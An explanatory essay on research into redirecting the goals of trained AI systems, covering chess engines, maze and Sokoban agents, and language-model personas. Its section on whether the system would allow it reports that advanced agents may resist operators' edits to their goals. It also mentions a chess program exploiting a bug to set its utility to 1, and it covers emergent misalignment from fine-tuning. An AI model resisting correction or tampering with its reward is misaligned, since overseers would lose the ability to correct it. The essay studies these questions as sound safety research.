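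Mark Xu, another alignment researcher, objected with the example of making Stockfish, a leading chess program, maximise the number of pawns it ever has instead of trying to win. That goal is trivial as stated, because each side starts with eight pawns and can never gain one, so suppose instead that the goal is to have as many pawns as possible after move 40.

| Part of the engine | What it does | Under the pawn goal |
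|---|---|---|
| Move rules | Give the position after each legal move | Still correct |
| Tree search | Compares lines of play by their scores | Still works |
| Evaluation | Estimates who is likely to win | Must be replaced |
| Endgame tables | Store the result of best play with few pieces left | Must be recomputed |

The old evaluation would steer the engine toward the wrong moves. Promoting a pawn to a queen gains about eight pawns' worth of material for a player who wants to win, since a queen is worth roughly nine pawns, but the pawn-hoarder just loses a pawn. A pawn count is an easy replacement, but it doesn't predict which pawns will still be on the board twenty moves later.

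The speed of the tree search also depends on the evaluation. With 35 legal moves in each position, looking eight moves ahead (counting both players' moves) involves 35⁸, or about 2.3 trillion, lines of play. Engines like Stockfish skip lines that can't affect the decision. If they always tried the best move first, they would need to examine only about 2 × 35⁴, or three million. The skipping rule works with any score, but it saves less if the engine tries the wrong moves first, as it would if it were given a new goal but still ordered moves by their chances of winning. This supports Xu's view that specialised heuristics multiply the speed of a search, so a general method without them may not be competitive.

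Of everything the new goal would make useless, endgame tables took the most work to produce. Lichess, a free chess site, offers an eight-piece table that takes up 63 tebibytes, even though it covers only positions where at least two opposing pawns block each other. Programs compute such tables by working backwards from finished games, much as the corridor agent worked backwards from its reward. The same method would work for the new goal, but someone would have to run it again.

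Xu concluded that finding equally good heuristics for pawns would probably take a second learning process. That would be relearning, although an engine that has the rules can simulate all the games it needs. This would be harder for MuZero, whose learned model may be inaccurate for moves it had no reason to play.

A commenter replied that an AI general enough to be worth worrying about must already cope with tasks it wasn't trained on. It could pursue human values less efficiently than its old goal, as long as it did so well enough. Xu answered that general ability is uneven. People can in principle devote themselves to building large cubes of iron, but they are much better at seeking status. An AI retargeted to human values might lose by a wide margin to rivals that kept their original goals. The commenter expected less competition and thought developers with good enough tools could retarget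 all the AIs that mattered.

Pawns are also an easy case for relearning because anyone can count them. Xu pointed out that an AI may have the concept of human values and still be unable to estimate how an action will affect those values in the long run. It would have to learn to make these estimates without a score to check them against.

### Which search to redirect

Shah distinguished two designs that Wentworth might mean. In one, the whole AI is a single search with a fixed goal. Training would then favor heuristics specific to that goal, since the search never needs any others. In the other, search is a subroutine of a larger system, which chooses subgoals, passes them to the search and carries out the resulting plans. Changing the subroutine's goal wouldn't change how the larger system chooses subgoals.

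Wentworth meant something like the second design, in which the search chooses many of the subgoals as it calls itself. The engineers should redirect only the "outermost call", the one that no other call made. In the route example, the outermost call has the goal "Seattle" and an inner call has the goal "Sacramento". To send the traveller to Denver instead, an engineer should replace "Seattle" with "Denver". If the engineer replaced the goal of every call, the planner couldn't look for a route to any intermediate stop.

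Shah found this design plausible for a trained network and saw no very strong reason why retargeting should fail on it, though it was unclear where the AI's concepts would be located. Shah still expected real systems to be tuned to the domains they were trained on, with search playing a minor role. Language models take new tasks from a prompt, but Shah has since said that this falls well short of having an explicitly represented goal that someone could find and replace.

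They also disagreed about whether an adult human could be retargeted. Shah doubted that anyone could do it easily, even with complete access to the brain. Wentworth thought it was possible because people take on new tasks all the time. Over a couple of years, for example, one colleague had found housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderated online debates and shipped books abroad in time for Christmas. But a person with one goal wired in would pursue it single-mindedly and be quite unlike a normal human.

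Wentworth added that most people mostly act from stored solutions and hardly use their search. This creates a difficulty for the proposal, because if an AI also acts mostly from habit, its engineers would have to change what starts the search as well as what the search is for. The overtrained mice knew enough to stop pressing the lever, but a different process controlled their behavior.

### Writing the goal in the system's concepts

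Even a perfect search needs a goal in a form it can use. *The Plan* (2023), one of Wentworth's yearly accounts of this research, describes supplying one as a translation problem. Engineers need to know which structures inside the network represent its concepts and have a precise account of the human concept they want to match.

On the network's side, researchers have usually decided in advance what counts as a unit, such as a single neuron or a direction in the space of activations. These units turn out to respond to several unrelated things. Wentworth thinks this happens because the researchers picked the units instead of discovering them. The same applies to ROME, a technique that can edit a language model so that it places the Eiffel Tower in Rome. ROME changes a small component of the network's weights, and that component tends to carry other meanings too.

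The translation doesn't have to be exact. Suppose the goal as written, Û, never differs from the intended goal U by more than ε. If the AI picks the plan x̂ that scores highest on Û, and x\* is the plan people would really want, then

U(x̂) ≥ Û(x̂) − ε ≥ Û(x\*) − ε ≥ U(x\*) − 2ε

so the result is at most 2ε worse than the best possible. This guarantee disappears if the two goals come apart badly anywhere the search can reach. Wentworth's illustration is the Soviet nail factory that had to maximise the number of nails and produced useless tacks. Number is a fair measure of output in an ordinary factory, but it stops being one when somebody optimises for it.

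The hope that AI concepts will resemble human ones comes partly from physics. *The Plan* (2025), by Wentworth and David Lorell, uses the example of gas in a box. Collisions between molecules amplify any uncertainty about their motion, so the only facts about the starting state that soon help to predict the gas are its energy, volume and number of molecules. A superintelligence would have to summarise the gas by the same three quantities as a human physicist. If most of the world is like this, people would have less to specify. *Alignment Targets and the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2023) argues that alignment targets take less effort to state the closer an AI's concepts are to human ones.

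However, human values may not be much like a gas. Humour and love may depend on how human minds work. If so, an AI built differently would have no particular reason to form the same concepts for its own use. It could still learn what people mean by the words, but the physical argument doesn't show that it will.

An AI's concepts also change as it learns. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* (2024) imagines an 18th-century altruist who asks whether animals have souls, in order to decide whether to eat meat. A modern person who wants to help can't look up the answer, because "soul" doesn't pick out what the altruist cares about. An AI could be in the altruist's position, because it learns each concept only as precisely as its training requires. Its concept of human welfare might therefore be vague. If it were retargeted to that concept, it could behave well for some time. But when it later learned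 finer distinctions, the old concept could turn into any of several new ones, and the retargeting wouldn't determine which.

Wentworth and Lorell's update keeps the plan of finding a target among the AI's concepts and retargeting the search, but calls it a "median plan", one of many that might work. Their own research is on abstraction, which they expect nearly all of those plans to need. Their main result so far concerns *natural latents*, summaries that can be worked out from many separate parts of a system and that account for everything those parts have in common, as energy does for different regions of the gas. The theory helps specify what information a good concept must contain, but not yet what form that information should take. They also have no established account of how a network comes to represent structure in its environment. The first of the three steps is therefore still a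 research problem, and Shallow Review's *Natural abstractions* lists the equivalent of only one to ten full-time researchers in the field.

### Whether the system would allow it

Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute objects that the first human-level AIs will probably be a tangle of mechanisms with no separate place for a goal. A far more advanced AI might reorganize itself so that it has one, but by then it wouldn't let anyone change the goal.

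The second half of this rests on an argument in Omohundro's *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). An agent is more likely to achieve almost any goal if it keeps pursuing it, so almost any sufficiently advanced agent has a reason to protect its goal, unless its designers counteract the tendency. Omohundro's later *Rational Agents Have Universal Drives* (2013) gives the example of a chess robot that resists being changed to play checkers as well, because it would then play less chess. There are exceptions; for example, an agent facing destruction may accept a change that preserves some of its original goals.

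*Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents* (Everitt, Filan and colleagues, 2016) shows that, for agents that can rewrite themselves, whether the argument holds depends on how the agent evaluates the future. Suppose the corridor agent is in cell 3, its reward is in cell 5, and it can swap its goal for one that gives a reward of 1 on every step forever. After the swap, it would avoid cell 5, because entering that cell ends the run.

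| How the agent judges the swap | Value of keeping the goal | Value of swapping |
|---|---|---|
| By its current goal, foreseeing its changed behaviour | 0.9 | 0 |
| By whichever goal it will have later | 0.9 | 10 |
| By its current goal, without foreseeing any change | 0.9 | 0.9 |

The first agent refuses. The second accepts eagerly, like the chess program in the paper that finds a bug in its text interface and uses it to make its utility always 1. The third is indifferent, so it might swap by accident. Everitt and colleagues proved that an agent of the first kind leaves its goal alone even if it can make any modification at any time, and they conclude that only this design makes the ability to modify itself harmless. The same property would hinder an operator who wanted to correct the goal. An agent that foresees an edit by someone else can make the same calculation and find that preventing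 the edit is worth 0.9.

An agent can make that calculation only if it represents its own goal as something that can change. The corridor agent's table has no entry for its reward, and PLDM's predictor has no variable for the cost function, so neither system could foresee being retargeted or resist it. An AI that knows it is a program with operators could do both.

Philosophers disagree about how far reason compels an agent to keep its goals. Southan, Ward and Semler (2025), in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, argue that an agent breaks no rule of instrumental rationality by dropping a goal. They reason that the agent can pursue the goal properly while it has it, and that neglecting the goal afterwards isn't a failure because the goal is no longer the agent's. Gallow, in *Instrumental Divergence*, finds that even an agent with randomly chosen desires would be biased towards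 preserving them. The two conclusions are compatible because an agent can tend to keep its goals without being rationally required to, and that tendency would be enough to cause trouble for an operator.

Wentworth's proposal already contains a reply. The engineers would probably retarget the system regularly during training, even while the search is only partly formed, so that a misaligned AI never gets the chance to defend its goal. The edits would begin before the system could resist them, and each would bring its goal closer to the intended one.

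Starting early has its own problems. If Soares is right, a young system has no distinct search to edit. It may also not have learned the concept the engineers want to point it at, and one commenter on Wentworth's post suggested keeping it in a sandbox until it has. So the method needs a period in which the search and the concept both exist and the system doesn't yet resist changes to its goal. Nobody has shown that such a period will occur, and it could be short if, as Wentworth thinks possible, an AI's abilities jump when it acquires general-purpose search.

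A commenter suggested a more modest use of the same tools. Instead of making the edit, engineers who detect a wrong goal could restart training with different settings, perhaps long before the run was due to finish. *The Pointer Resolution Problem* instead proposes making the intended target part of the reward at every step of training, so that the AI's concept of it grows more precise as the AI learns. People would then have to specify the target well enough to train on it.

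## Attempts to change the goals of small trained networks

Wentworth's proposal requires a trained network to contain a search and a place where an engineer can set the search's goal. Researchers have looked for these in three small networks that play games. All three learned by model-free reinforcement learning, so nobody gave them a world model or a planner. No one has yet shown that any of the three contains both a search and a place to set its goal.

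### A goal feature in a maze agent

The earliest of these experiments used a network that had learned the wrong goal. Langosco and colleagues had trained it to find cheese in random mazes, always placing the cheese near the top right corner. When they put the cheese elsewhere, the network sometimes went to it and sometimes headed for the corner. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) then studied how this 3.5-million-parameter network chose between the cheese and the corner.

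In about 5,000 mazes, the researchers examined the square where the route to the cheese splits from the route to the corner. Three distances predicted the agent's choice with 82.4% accuracy, compared with 71.4% for always guessing "cheese". The straight-line distance to the cheese mattered even after controlling for walking distance, so the agent was more attracted to cheese that looked close in the picture.

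Halfway through, the network computes 128 grids of numbers, called channels, each laid out like the maze. The researchers moved the cheese around and found 11 channels with high values wherever it was. To test what these channels did, they ran the network on one maze but replaced the 11 channels with values computed from another. The swap changed the agent's most likely move at the fork in 11% of 200 mazes when the cheese was in the same place in both mazes, and in 40% when it was in a different place.

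They then edited a channel by hand, without retraining the network. Setting one number out of 32,768 to 5.5 often made the agent ignore the real cheese and walk to the matching part of the maze. They measured control as the average per-step probability that the agent would follow the direct route to a chosen square. In 13-by-13 mazes without cheese, this was 0.647 when they edited one channel and 0.695 when they edited all 11. At those rates, the agent would follow a ten-step route without deviating 1.3% and 2.6% of the time, respectively. Putting real cheese on the square worked better than either edit, so the network must also track cheese in ways the researchers hadn't found. Control weakened as the chosen square got farther from the usual path to the top right.

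Mini and colleagues also tried steering the agent by adding a fixed list of numbers, called a steering vector, to the network's activations while it ran. They made one vector by subtracting the activations for a maze without cheese from those for the same maze with cheese. Subtracting this vector made the agent less likely to go for the cheese, but adding it had no effect. Adding a vector for the top right corner attracted the agent to that corner, but subtracting it didn't repel the agent.

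The swapped channels are better evidence than the manual edit because they contained values the network had computed, whereas the researchers had tuned the 5.5 until it worked. *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?* (2026) does a similar check on language models by rescaling a steering vector to the size of the change that a correct prompt would produce and testing whether the vector still works.

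Mini and colleagues describe the network's goals as retargetable, but their edits mostly made the agent act as if the cheese were somewhere else. As with the Frisbee on the frozen lake, this changed the goal's location but not the kind of goal. Editing the channels can only give the agent a different place to go, not another kind of goal such as taking the longest route.

### A search in a network with no world model

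Researchers found something closer to the search itself in a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle game. The player pushes four boxes onto four targets in an eight-by-eight grid. Boxes can't be pulled, so one careless push can make a level unsolvable. In 2019, Guez and colleagues trained a network to play the game by running its three layers three times before each move. It solved more levels when given a few extra steps to compute before moving, which suggested that it was planning.

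Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, looked for the agent's plans with linear probes, which are classifiers that predict a fact from a weighted sum of a network's activations. For each square, one probe predicted whether the agent would later push a box off it, and in which direction. Another predicted whether the agent would step onto the square, and from which side.

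A probe can also learn to work out the answer itself, so the researchers trained other probes on the raw board for comparison. *Interpreting planning in model-free RL*, a summary of the same work, reports the results on a scale from 0 to 1. Probes on the activations scored above 0.86 for boxes and above 0.8 for the agent, compared with 0.25 and 0.2 for probes on the board. The network had therefore computed something about its future moves that a simple classifier couldn't get from the board.

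Probe readings at each round of computation showed how the plans formed. The network extended several routes at once, forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and replaced some that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers made the agent wait for five steps, its plans became more accurate.

This account of a two-way search rested on looking at examples until Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, traced it to the network's weights:

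- *Path channels* store the plan. Each stands for a direction, and a high value on a square means that a box there will go that way.
- Small groups of weights copy a high value from one square to the next, which extends the route. They encode where a push leads, so they form part of a transition model.
- Obstacles produce negative values, which spread back along a route and erase it.
- If two routes compete for a square, the one with the higher value suppresses the other.

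Erasing the information that the 59 path channels carried over from the previous step cut the network's solve rate by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the 37 other channels.

In *Can AI Agents Make Open-Ended Scientific Discovery?*, Du and Chung (October 2026) gave a trained Sokoban network to a group of AI research agents without telling them what Bush and colleagues had found. The agents rediscovered 75.8% of the findings on average, but not the two-way search. They were better at reading the network's plans than at using them to change its behaviour.

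### Changing the plan but not the goal

Bush and colleagues used levels with a short route and a long one to test whether the plans control behaviour. They added the probe's vector for "never" to squares on the short route, and its vector for the required direction at the start of the long one. The agent took the long route in 98.8% of levels where the routes were for the agent itself, and pushed the box along the long route in 80.6% of levels where they were for a box. With vectors from untrained probes, the rates were 27.8% and 4.1%.

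These levels were designed for the purpose, but an earlier study by a team at FAR AI, a research organisation, used ordinary hard levels. In that study, *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban*, Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues (2024) compared how well each probe predicted the agent's behaviour with how often editing the activations along the probe's direction changed that behaviour as intended. The best-case figures allow more alternatives. For example, a box edit counts as successful if any other sensible direction worked.

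| What the probe predicts | Prediction score (out of 100) | Edits that worked, average | Edits that worked, best case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direction of each box | 86.4 | 49.3% | 82.5% |
| Direction of the agent | 72.3 | 7.1% | 20.7% |
| Next box | 74.2 | 5.5% | 15.1% |
| Next target | 54.3 | 4.6% | 13.2% |

The probe predicted the next box well, but editing along its direction had very little effect. As with the overtrained mice, the information was present but may not have been guiding the behaviour. The later work on path channels supports this explanation, because it found that the probes had also given weight to channels that merely varied with the plan.

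Even successful edits didn't last. When the researchers stopped forcing a poor plan on the agent, it usually made a better one and followed it. The edits had changed the plan, but the planning process was still directed at the original goal.

Sokoban doesn't really test whether a network can take on a new goal, because every level has the same one. The targets are part of the picture, and the network starts its backward routes from them, so moving a target changes the level but not the goal. Editing the activations to create a false target would probably only repeat the cheese experiment. The weights that encode where a push leads might be useful for another goal, such as keeping every box away from the walls, but the network's training never required it to accept one.

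Taufeeque and colleagues came closest to changing a preference when they made the agent take the longer of two routes. The reward in training subtracts 0.1 for each step, but the path channels don't record how long a route is. The agent tends to choose shorter routes because they connect a box to a target sooner. The researchers had found no stored preference for short routes to edit, so they interfered with the competition between the two routes.

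Researchers also disagree about whether the network searches. The 2024 study found no sign that it compared the values of competing plans, though the team had low confidence in this. The 2025 study argues that activations in the path channels work much like Q-values, and that the network is therefore a *mesa-optimiser*, a trained system that pursues a goal by internal reasoning. A commenter on *Pacing Outside the Box*, the post in which FAR AI introduced its copy of the network, asked whether extra time might simply let the network analyse the current board more deeply. The weight analysis makes that less likely. FAR AI eventually aims to find where such networks evaluate plans and then modify their goals, but the Sokoban studies have so far modified only plans.

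### Looking for goals in Craftax

Craftax, a two-dimensional game inspired by Minecraft, has a wider choice of goals. An agent has to survive, fight monsters, gather resources and make tools, and it earns rewards for a series of achievements. *Searching for Goals*, a post prompted by Wentworth's proposal, describes an attempt to redirect a Craftax agent. The agent was a transformer with about 5 million parameters. It was trained for a billion steps and chose its actions based on a record of recent observations.

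The investigator first guessed that the agent might store its current goal in its activations, and trained linear probes to predict a range of likely goals. The probes were highly accurate, but so were probes trained on the raw observation. What the agent sees and carries often makes the sensible next action obvious. For instance, if the agent has a pickaxe and is standing beside coal, a probe can predict that it will mine the coal, whether or not the agent represents that as a goal. The same comparison was informative in Sokoban because a probe could predict so little from the raw board.

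If the observation already reveals the goal, the two kinds of probe will score about equally whether or not the agent stores a goal, so a tie doesn't show that it has none. Steering is a better test, because adding a vector that represents a goal to the activations should change what the agent pursues. When the investigator added the probes' vectors, the agent did not pursue the other goals.

The post concludes that the agent doesn't appear to represent explicit goals. The Sokoban results suggest that the probes may instead have found directions that predict behaviour without controlling it. Probe directions for facts about the world can influence a model's predictions. Zhang's *What Do World Models Learn in RL?* studied two world models trained on the video games Breakout and Pong. Linear probes could read object positions from them, and shifting the hidden states along the probes' directions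 changed the models' predictions accordingly.

### Transplanting weights from a fine-tuned copy

The investigator's second guess was that goals might be built into the weights. Earlier work on language models had recovered much of the benefit of fine-tuning by moving a small share of the changed weights into the original model. *Searching for Goals* adapts this method:

1. Train a copy of the agent for another 50 million steps with a new reward, such as one for killing cows and nothing else. Penalise changes to the weights heavily.
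2. Rank the weights by how much they changed.
3. Copy only the most-changed weights into the original agent.
4. Measure how much of the new reward this agent earns over 1,000 episodes.

Changing between 500 and 50,000 of the original agent's weights, or 0.01% to 1% of the total, was enough for it to do as well as the fine-tuned copy on new objectives, including killing cows, crafting torches and building bridges across water.

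Fine-tuning on coal might only strengthen existing reflexes that apply when coal is nearby. The post favours this explanation over the idea that the investigator found a small goal component and replaced its contents. It compares the reflexes to "shards", learned tendencies that become active in particular situations. The original agent could already perform the actions involved, since most of them had earned it a reward the first time in each episode and the others were useful for getting around. Strengthening a reflex should take far fewer changes than learning a new skill. The penalty in step 1 also discouraged widespread changes, so the small number of changed weights partly reflects how the investigator trained the copy.

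The transplanted weights also seemed to be tied to particular goals. The investigator found no common set that could be redirected to any goal, and left open whether the weights evaluate goals at all. Finding the weights for a new goal requires first training a copy of the agent on that goal, so the method still relies on relearning. This extra training took a twentieth as long as the original run, and the transplant did not shorten it. A goal for which the agent had no existing behaviour would probably need much more training. The investigator suggests that this might be less of a problem for agents based on language models, which may have learned goals about almost anything from text.

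### What would count as a true redirection

A convincing test would edit an agent's network to give it a goal it had never trained on, with no further training, and see whether it could work out a long series of steps. For example, a Craftax agent might have to build a stone wall around a cow. It would need to leave the cow, find and mine stone, come back and place the blocks, so a reflex set off by seeing a cow would not be enough. If someone then blocked the way back, the agent should find another route. The same edit should also work for other goals, such as a wall around a tree. Otherwise the researchers might have found a way to trigger one behaviour rather than to set goals in general.

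In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied a language model that moved through a grid towards a goal square. They could decode the goal's approximate location and multi-step plans from the model's activations, but they didn't try to change either.

*Policy Gradient Steering* (2026) turns a temporary objective into a steering vector. People score a small batch of the agent's games by the new objective, and the method uses gradients to find which change in the activations would favour the better-scoring behaviour. They can then add that vector, strengthen it, combine it with others or remove it without changing the trained policy. The paper tests this in chess and a football game. Unlike the maze edits, the method can take an objective the agent's designers never planned for. It also needs much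 less than a fine-tuning run, but it still learns from scored experience, and a fixed vector can probably bring out only behaviour the policy is already capable of.

*Emergent temporal abstractions in autoregressive models enable hierarchical reinforcement learning* (Kobayashi, Schimpf and colleagues at Google, 2025) describes the nearest thing to a goal input inside a trained network. The team trained networks to predict the actions of expert agents that visited coloured locations in a set order. Some experts moved through a grid, and others controlled a simulated four-legged robot. The training data contained no rewards or goal labels, but in the grid world a linear probe of the network's activations could identify which subgoal an expert was pursuing.

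The researchers then froze the network and trained a small matrix U for each subgoal, such as walking to the red location. The matrix changes the activations e partway through the network:

e ← e + Ue

While the matrix for red is active, the network controls the robot's joints and steers it around walls until it reaches red. The researchers switched the matrices on one after another, and the agent completed sequences that were longer than any in the training data and in orders that never appeared there. The success rate was high, and the network itself was unchanged. The subgoal could be read from the middle of the network through its last layer, but the matrices worked best in the middle. Steering with a probe's vector may therefore fail in other networks because researchers apply it in the wrong place.

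These matrices allow several goals to be set at one point in the network and produce long, flexible behaviour, which neither the maze edits nor the Craftax transplants achieved. But the researchers had to train each matrix on labelled recordings of experts pursuing its subgoal, and a person chose when to switch between them. In a later version, a second network discovered the subgoals without labels, then learned by trial and error which to pursue for a new reward. Both versions recombine goals that the experts had pursued, so a different kind of goal, such as staying as far as possible from red, would still need new training.

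## Language models trained to predict and then given goals

The networks that Kobayashi and colleagues steered had learned only to predict what expert agents would do next. Language models also start by learning only to predict, but they predict text instead of movements. Developers split a huge collection of documents into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and train a network to predict each token from the ones before it. This stage, called pretraining, uses no task reward. To predict the next line of a chemistry textbook or a football match report, the network has to learn some chemistry and football, so it acquires broad knowledge before anyone has chosen a use for it.

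Developers then train the network further with examples of good answers and with reinforcement learning, in which a grader (often a program or another model) scores its outputs. This post-training gives the model dispositions, such as answering helpfully and refusing dangerous requests. Finally, a prompt sets the task, so the same model can translate a contract or look for errors in it, depending on one sentence from the user.

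A user can retarget a language model by stating a new goal in the prompt. The weights stay fixed and the model recomputes only its output, so this seems the easiest retargeting of the cases so far. But the model is a goal-independent world model with a goal attached only if it can use what it has learned for whatever goal the prompt sets, and if developers can change its preferences without disturbing the rest of its behaviour. Experiments have found problems with both conditions.

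### Goals learned along with the facts

The text a language model learns to predict is full of people pursuing goals. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as the traits, values and style that persist across one speaker's documents. Inferring the persona makes the speaker's next words easier to predict, so prediction may teach a network to simulate many personas. Marks and colleagues built on this idea in their persona selection model. As *Story Imprinting* (2026) summarises it, a network learns during pretraining to simulate people, fictional characters and AIs, and post-training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. *R²A* (2026) notes that the prompt also affects which persona the language model expresses.

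If this account is right, pretraining supplies possible goals as well as knowledge, which would complicate plans to make AI safe by building predictors with no goals. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026) offers some support for this account. It found that directions for character traits, extracted from a network's activations early in pretraining, still steered the finished model.

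Post-training can change a model's dispositions, such as when it refuses requests, while leaving its stored knowledge largely in place. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, 2025) compared models before and after post-training and found that the networks still stored facts in the same places, but the direction that controls refusal had changed.

### Models that predict orbits but not forces

In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) asked whether accurate prediction gives a model knowledge it can use for a related task. They chose planetary motion because Kepler's and Newton's laws both predict where a planet will go, but only Newton's give the force on it.

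The researchers simulated ten million solar systems and wrote each one as a sequence of positions. A transformer with 109 million parameters learned to predict the next position. Its predictions for new solar systems were almost perfect, with an R² above 0.9999 (1 would be exact).

They then fine-tuned the model to predict the force on each planet in our own solar system, using 1% of the true forces as examples. Its predictions for the rest were poor. To find out what rule it was following, they fine-tuned it on forces from a larger set of solar systems and had a program search for formulas that fitted its answers. The true law is

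F ∝ m₁m₂ / r²

where m₁ and m₂ are the two masses and r is the distance between them. Five samples of the model's answers produced five different formulas. One was F ∝ cos(cos(2.19 m₁)), which ignores distance altogether. A simple method that received the true masses, positions and velocities recovered Newton's law from all five samples.

Vafa and colleagues also devised a more general test, which they applied to the board game Othello:

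1. They train a network to predict the next move in millions of games.
2. They label every board position 0 or 1 at random.
3. They fine-tune the network on 100 examples, each pairing a sequence of moves with the label of the resulting board.
4. They check whether it gives the same label to different sequences that lead to the same board, and whether it separates sequences that lead to different boards.
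5. They repeat the test with 100 sets of labels.

The transformer's top prediction was a legal move 99.9% of the time. On the labelling test, however, it did no better than a network that had never seen a game:

| Test of the transformer | No earlier training | Trained to predict moves |
|---|---|---|
| Same label for the same board (1 is perfect) | 0.708 | 0.703 |
| Different labels for different boards (1 is perfect) | 0.843 | 0.624 |
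| Learning to tell which colour has more tiles | 75.4% correct | 95.6% correct |

The last row comes from a separate experiment and supports the opposite conclusion. Learning to predict moves greatly helped the model answer a new question about the board, even though it didn't treat the board as a single state.

The model was more likely to confuse two boards if they allowed the same legal moves. MuZero's training had a similar effect, since its model only had to capture distinctions that mattered for reward. Pretraining has no such reward, but predicting the next token is still a task that favours some distinctions over others.

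Another test used a world almost identical to the five-cell corridor. Every network predicted only legal moves. When they had to learn random labels for the cells, the transformer scored 0.483 for giving the same cell the same label, while an LSTM, an older design that processes one move at a time, scored 0.782. The transformer may have had less need to keep track of the cell because it can access the whole sequence at every step, whereas an LSTM has to carry its position forward from move to move.

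### Disputes over the orbit result

*From Kepler to Newton* (Liu, Sanborn and colleagues, 2026) attributes the failure to the way Vafa and colleagues set up the model. They divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and gave each bin a random code, so the model had to learn during training which positions were close together. Even after training, a linear readout of the codes recovered positions with an R² of only about 0.86. A model that represents positions this inaccurately can't reliably calculate distances, let alone forces that follow an inverse-square law.

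Liu and colleagues instead gave a transformer the coordinates as continuous numbers and added noise during training to stop errors from building up. Given many past positions, the model fitted an ellipse and continued the curve, as Kepler would have done. When they restricted it to the most recent positions, it developed internal representations of Newtonian forces. Under Newton's laws, the current position and the one before it are enough to calculate the next, so the model still had the information to apply those laws but too little to fit a long curve.

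Architecture can therefore determine which of two equally predictive models a network learns. But restricting a language model to the last few words would make it useless for most text, so this fix wouldn't work here.

*Beyond Behavioural Evaluations for Assessing World Models* objects more broadly that a model that fails a test of this kind may still have the knowledge. Researchers who claim that it doesn't must either look inside the network or argue that their test brings out everything the model can do. The overtrained mice, for example, had knowledge that their behaviour didn't show. But if a model can't apply its knowledge to a new task, that knowledge is of little use to someone trying to retarget the model until they find a way to access it.

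Vafa and colleagues also ran a small test on o3, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which were advanced language models in 2025. Each model received the positions in five solar systems and ten true force values for each system. Most of their estimates of the remaining values were poor. The researchers didn't tell the models that the values were forces, so the test measured whether the models would recognise the law on their own, which is harder than applying it on request.

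### Facts that the model can use in only one direction

The format of the training examples can limit what a model does with a fact. Lampinen, Chaudhry and colleagues fine-tuned Gemini 1.5 Flash on facts about invented celebrities (*On the generalization of language models from in-context learning and finetuning*, 2025). The examples typically gave a name followed by a description, such as "the director of" a certain film. The fine-tuned model was almost always wrong when it had to reverse this order and pick the name that went with a description. An unmodified model was almost always right when the researchers put the whole training set in its prompt instead.

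*Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects this failure to experiments on rats from 1929 onwards. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water in a maze, but ran straight to them when they later needed them. They had learned something that was useless for their current goal but useful for a later one, which psychologists call latent learning. The test complements outcome devaluation because the outcome gains value instead of losing it.

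The researchers built a similar test for artificial agents. Each maze contained 20 objects, and the agent received the name of the one to reach. In training, 15 served as goals. The agent passed the other five many times but never had to go to them. It later reached the familiar goals from new starting points, but did much worse on the other five, and some of its successes there could have come from wandering. Agents that learned by reinforcement and agents that imitated perfect routes both had this problem, even though training also required them to reconstruct what they saw, so they couldn't ignore the other objects.

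A test with codebooks distinguishes more clearly between having knowledge and using it. The model learned 4,096 codebooks, each mapping 40 symbols to others. Some entries appeared in a codebook's definition but never in an exercise. The model could recite the definition, and it could translate those entries if the definition was in the prompt, but it almost always failed to translate them when the definition was not there.

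As a remedy, the researchers tested retrieving a relevant past experience and putting it in the model's context. This largely solved the problem on the codebooks and on a set of reversed facts. It also helped in the mazes, though the agents still did much worse on the unfamiliar goals than on the familiar ones. The researchers guaranteed that the retrieved experiences included the relevant one, which a real system would have to find for itself. The model also needed training examples that gave it practice at using information in its context. Without them, success fell to about 12% on the reversed facts and 6% on the codebooks.

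Another remedy is to have a model write out the implications of its training data and train it on those too. In the experiments with Gemini, this often worked better than putting the facts in the prompt. But someone has to guess in advance which implications a future task will need.

Models sometimes combine facts from separate documents. *Latent learning* discusses an earlier study in which a model learned that the Pangolin chatbot answers in German and that a company called Latent AI makes Pangolin. When the prompt addressed the model as Latent's AI, it could answer in German. Lampinen and colleagues note that associations between the words may be enough to produce this result, and that success rates in such studies are usually low. In their own tests, ordinary training did fairly well when related facts hinted at the answer. A prompt therefore seems to set a new goal most reliably when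 it also contains the necessary facts, or when training used them in a similar way.

### Narrow training that changes broad behaviour

Training a model on a narrow task can greatly change its behavior outside that task, which suggests that the model may not store each preference separately. In 2025, Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to write insecure code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues, 2025) reports that the model then gave stereotypically malicious answers to questions unrelated to code. Researchers call this effect emergent misalignment.

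*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) describes a control from the original study in which the training examples presented the vulnerable code as material for a security course. Most of the broad misalignment disappeared. The code was nearly identical, so the difference must have come from what the examples implied about the intentions behind it. On the persona account, insecure code supplied without warning is evidence of a malicious speaker, and fine-tuning on it strengthens that character in every context.

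Several experiments have found directions in the activations that behave as this account predicts. Wang and colleagues compared models before and after fine-tuning and found that a "toxic persona" feature controlled the effect most strongly. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* located a small set of directions in a model before any fine-tuning. Blocking them during fine-tuning reduced broad misalignment from 27.7% to zero, and adding them to the original model raised it to as much as 45.4%.

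Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, studied four models with public weights. Strengthening a single feature caused up to 62% of an aligned model's answers to be misaligned, and steering features in misaligned models brought the rate almost back to normal. They traced the features to web documents about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on questions and answers made from the content of those documents reliably caused misalignment, but fine-tuning on the documents themselves did not.

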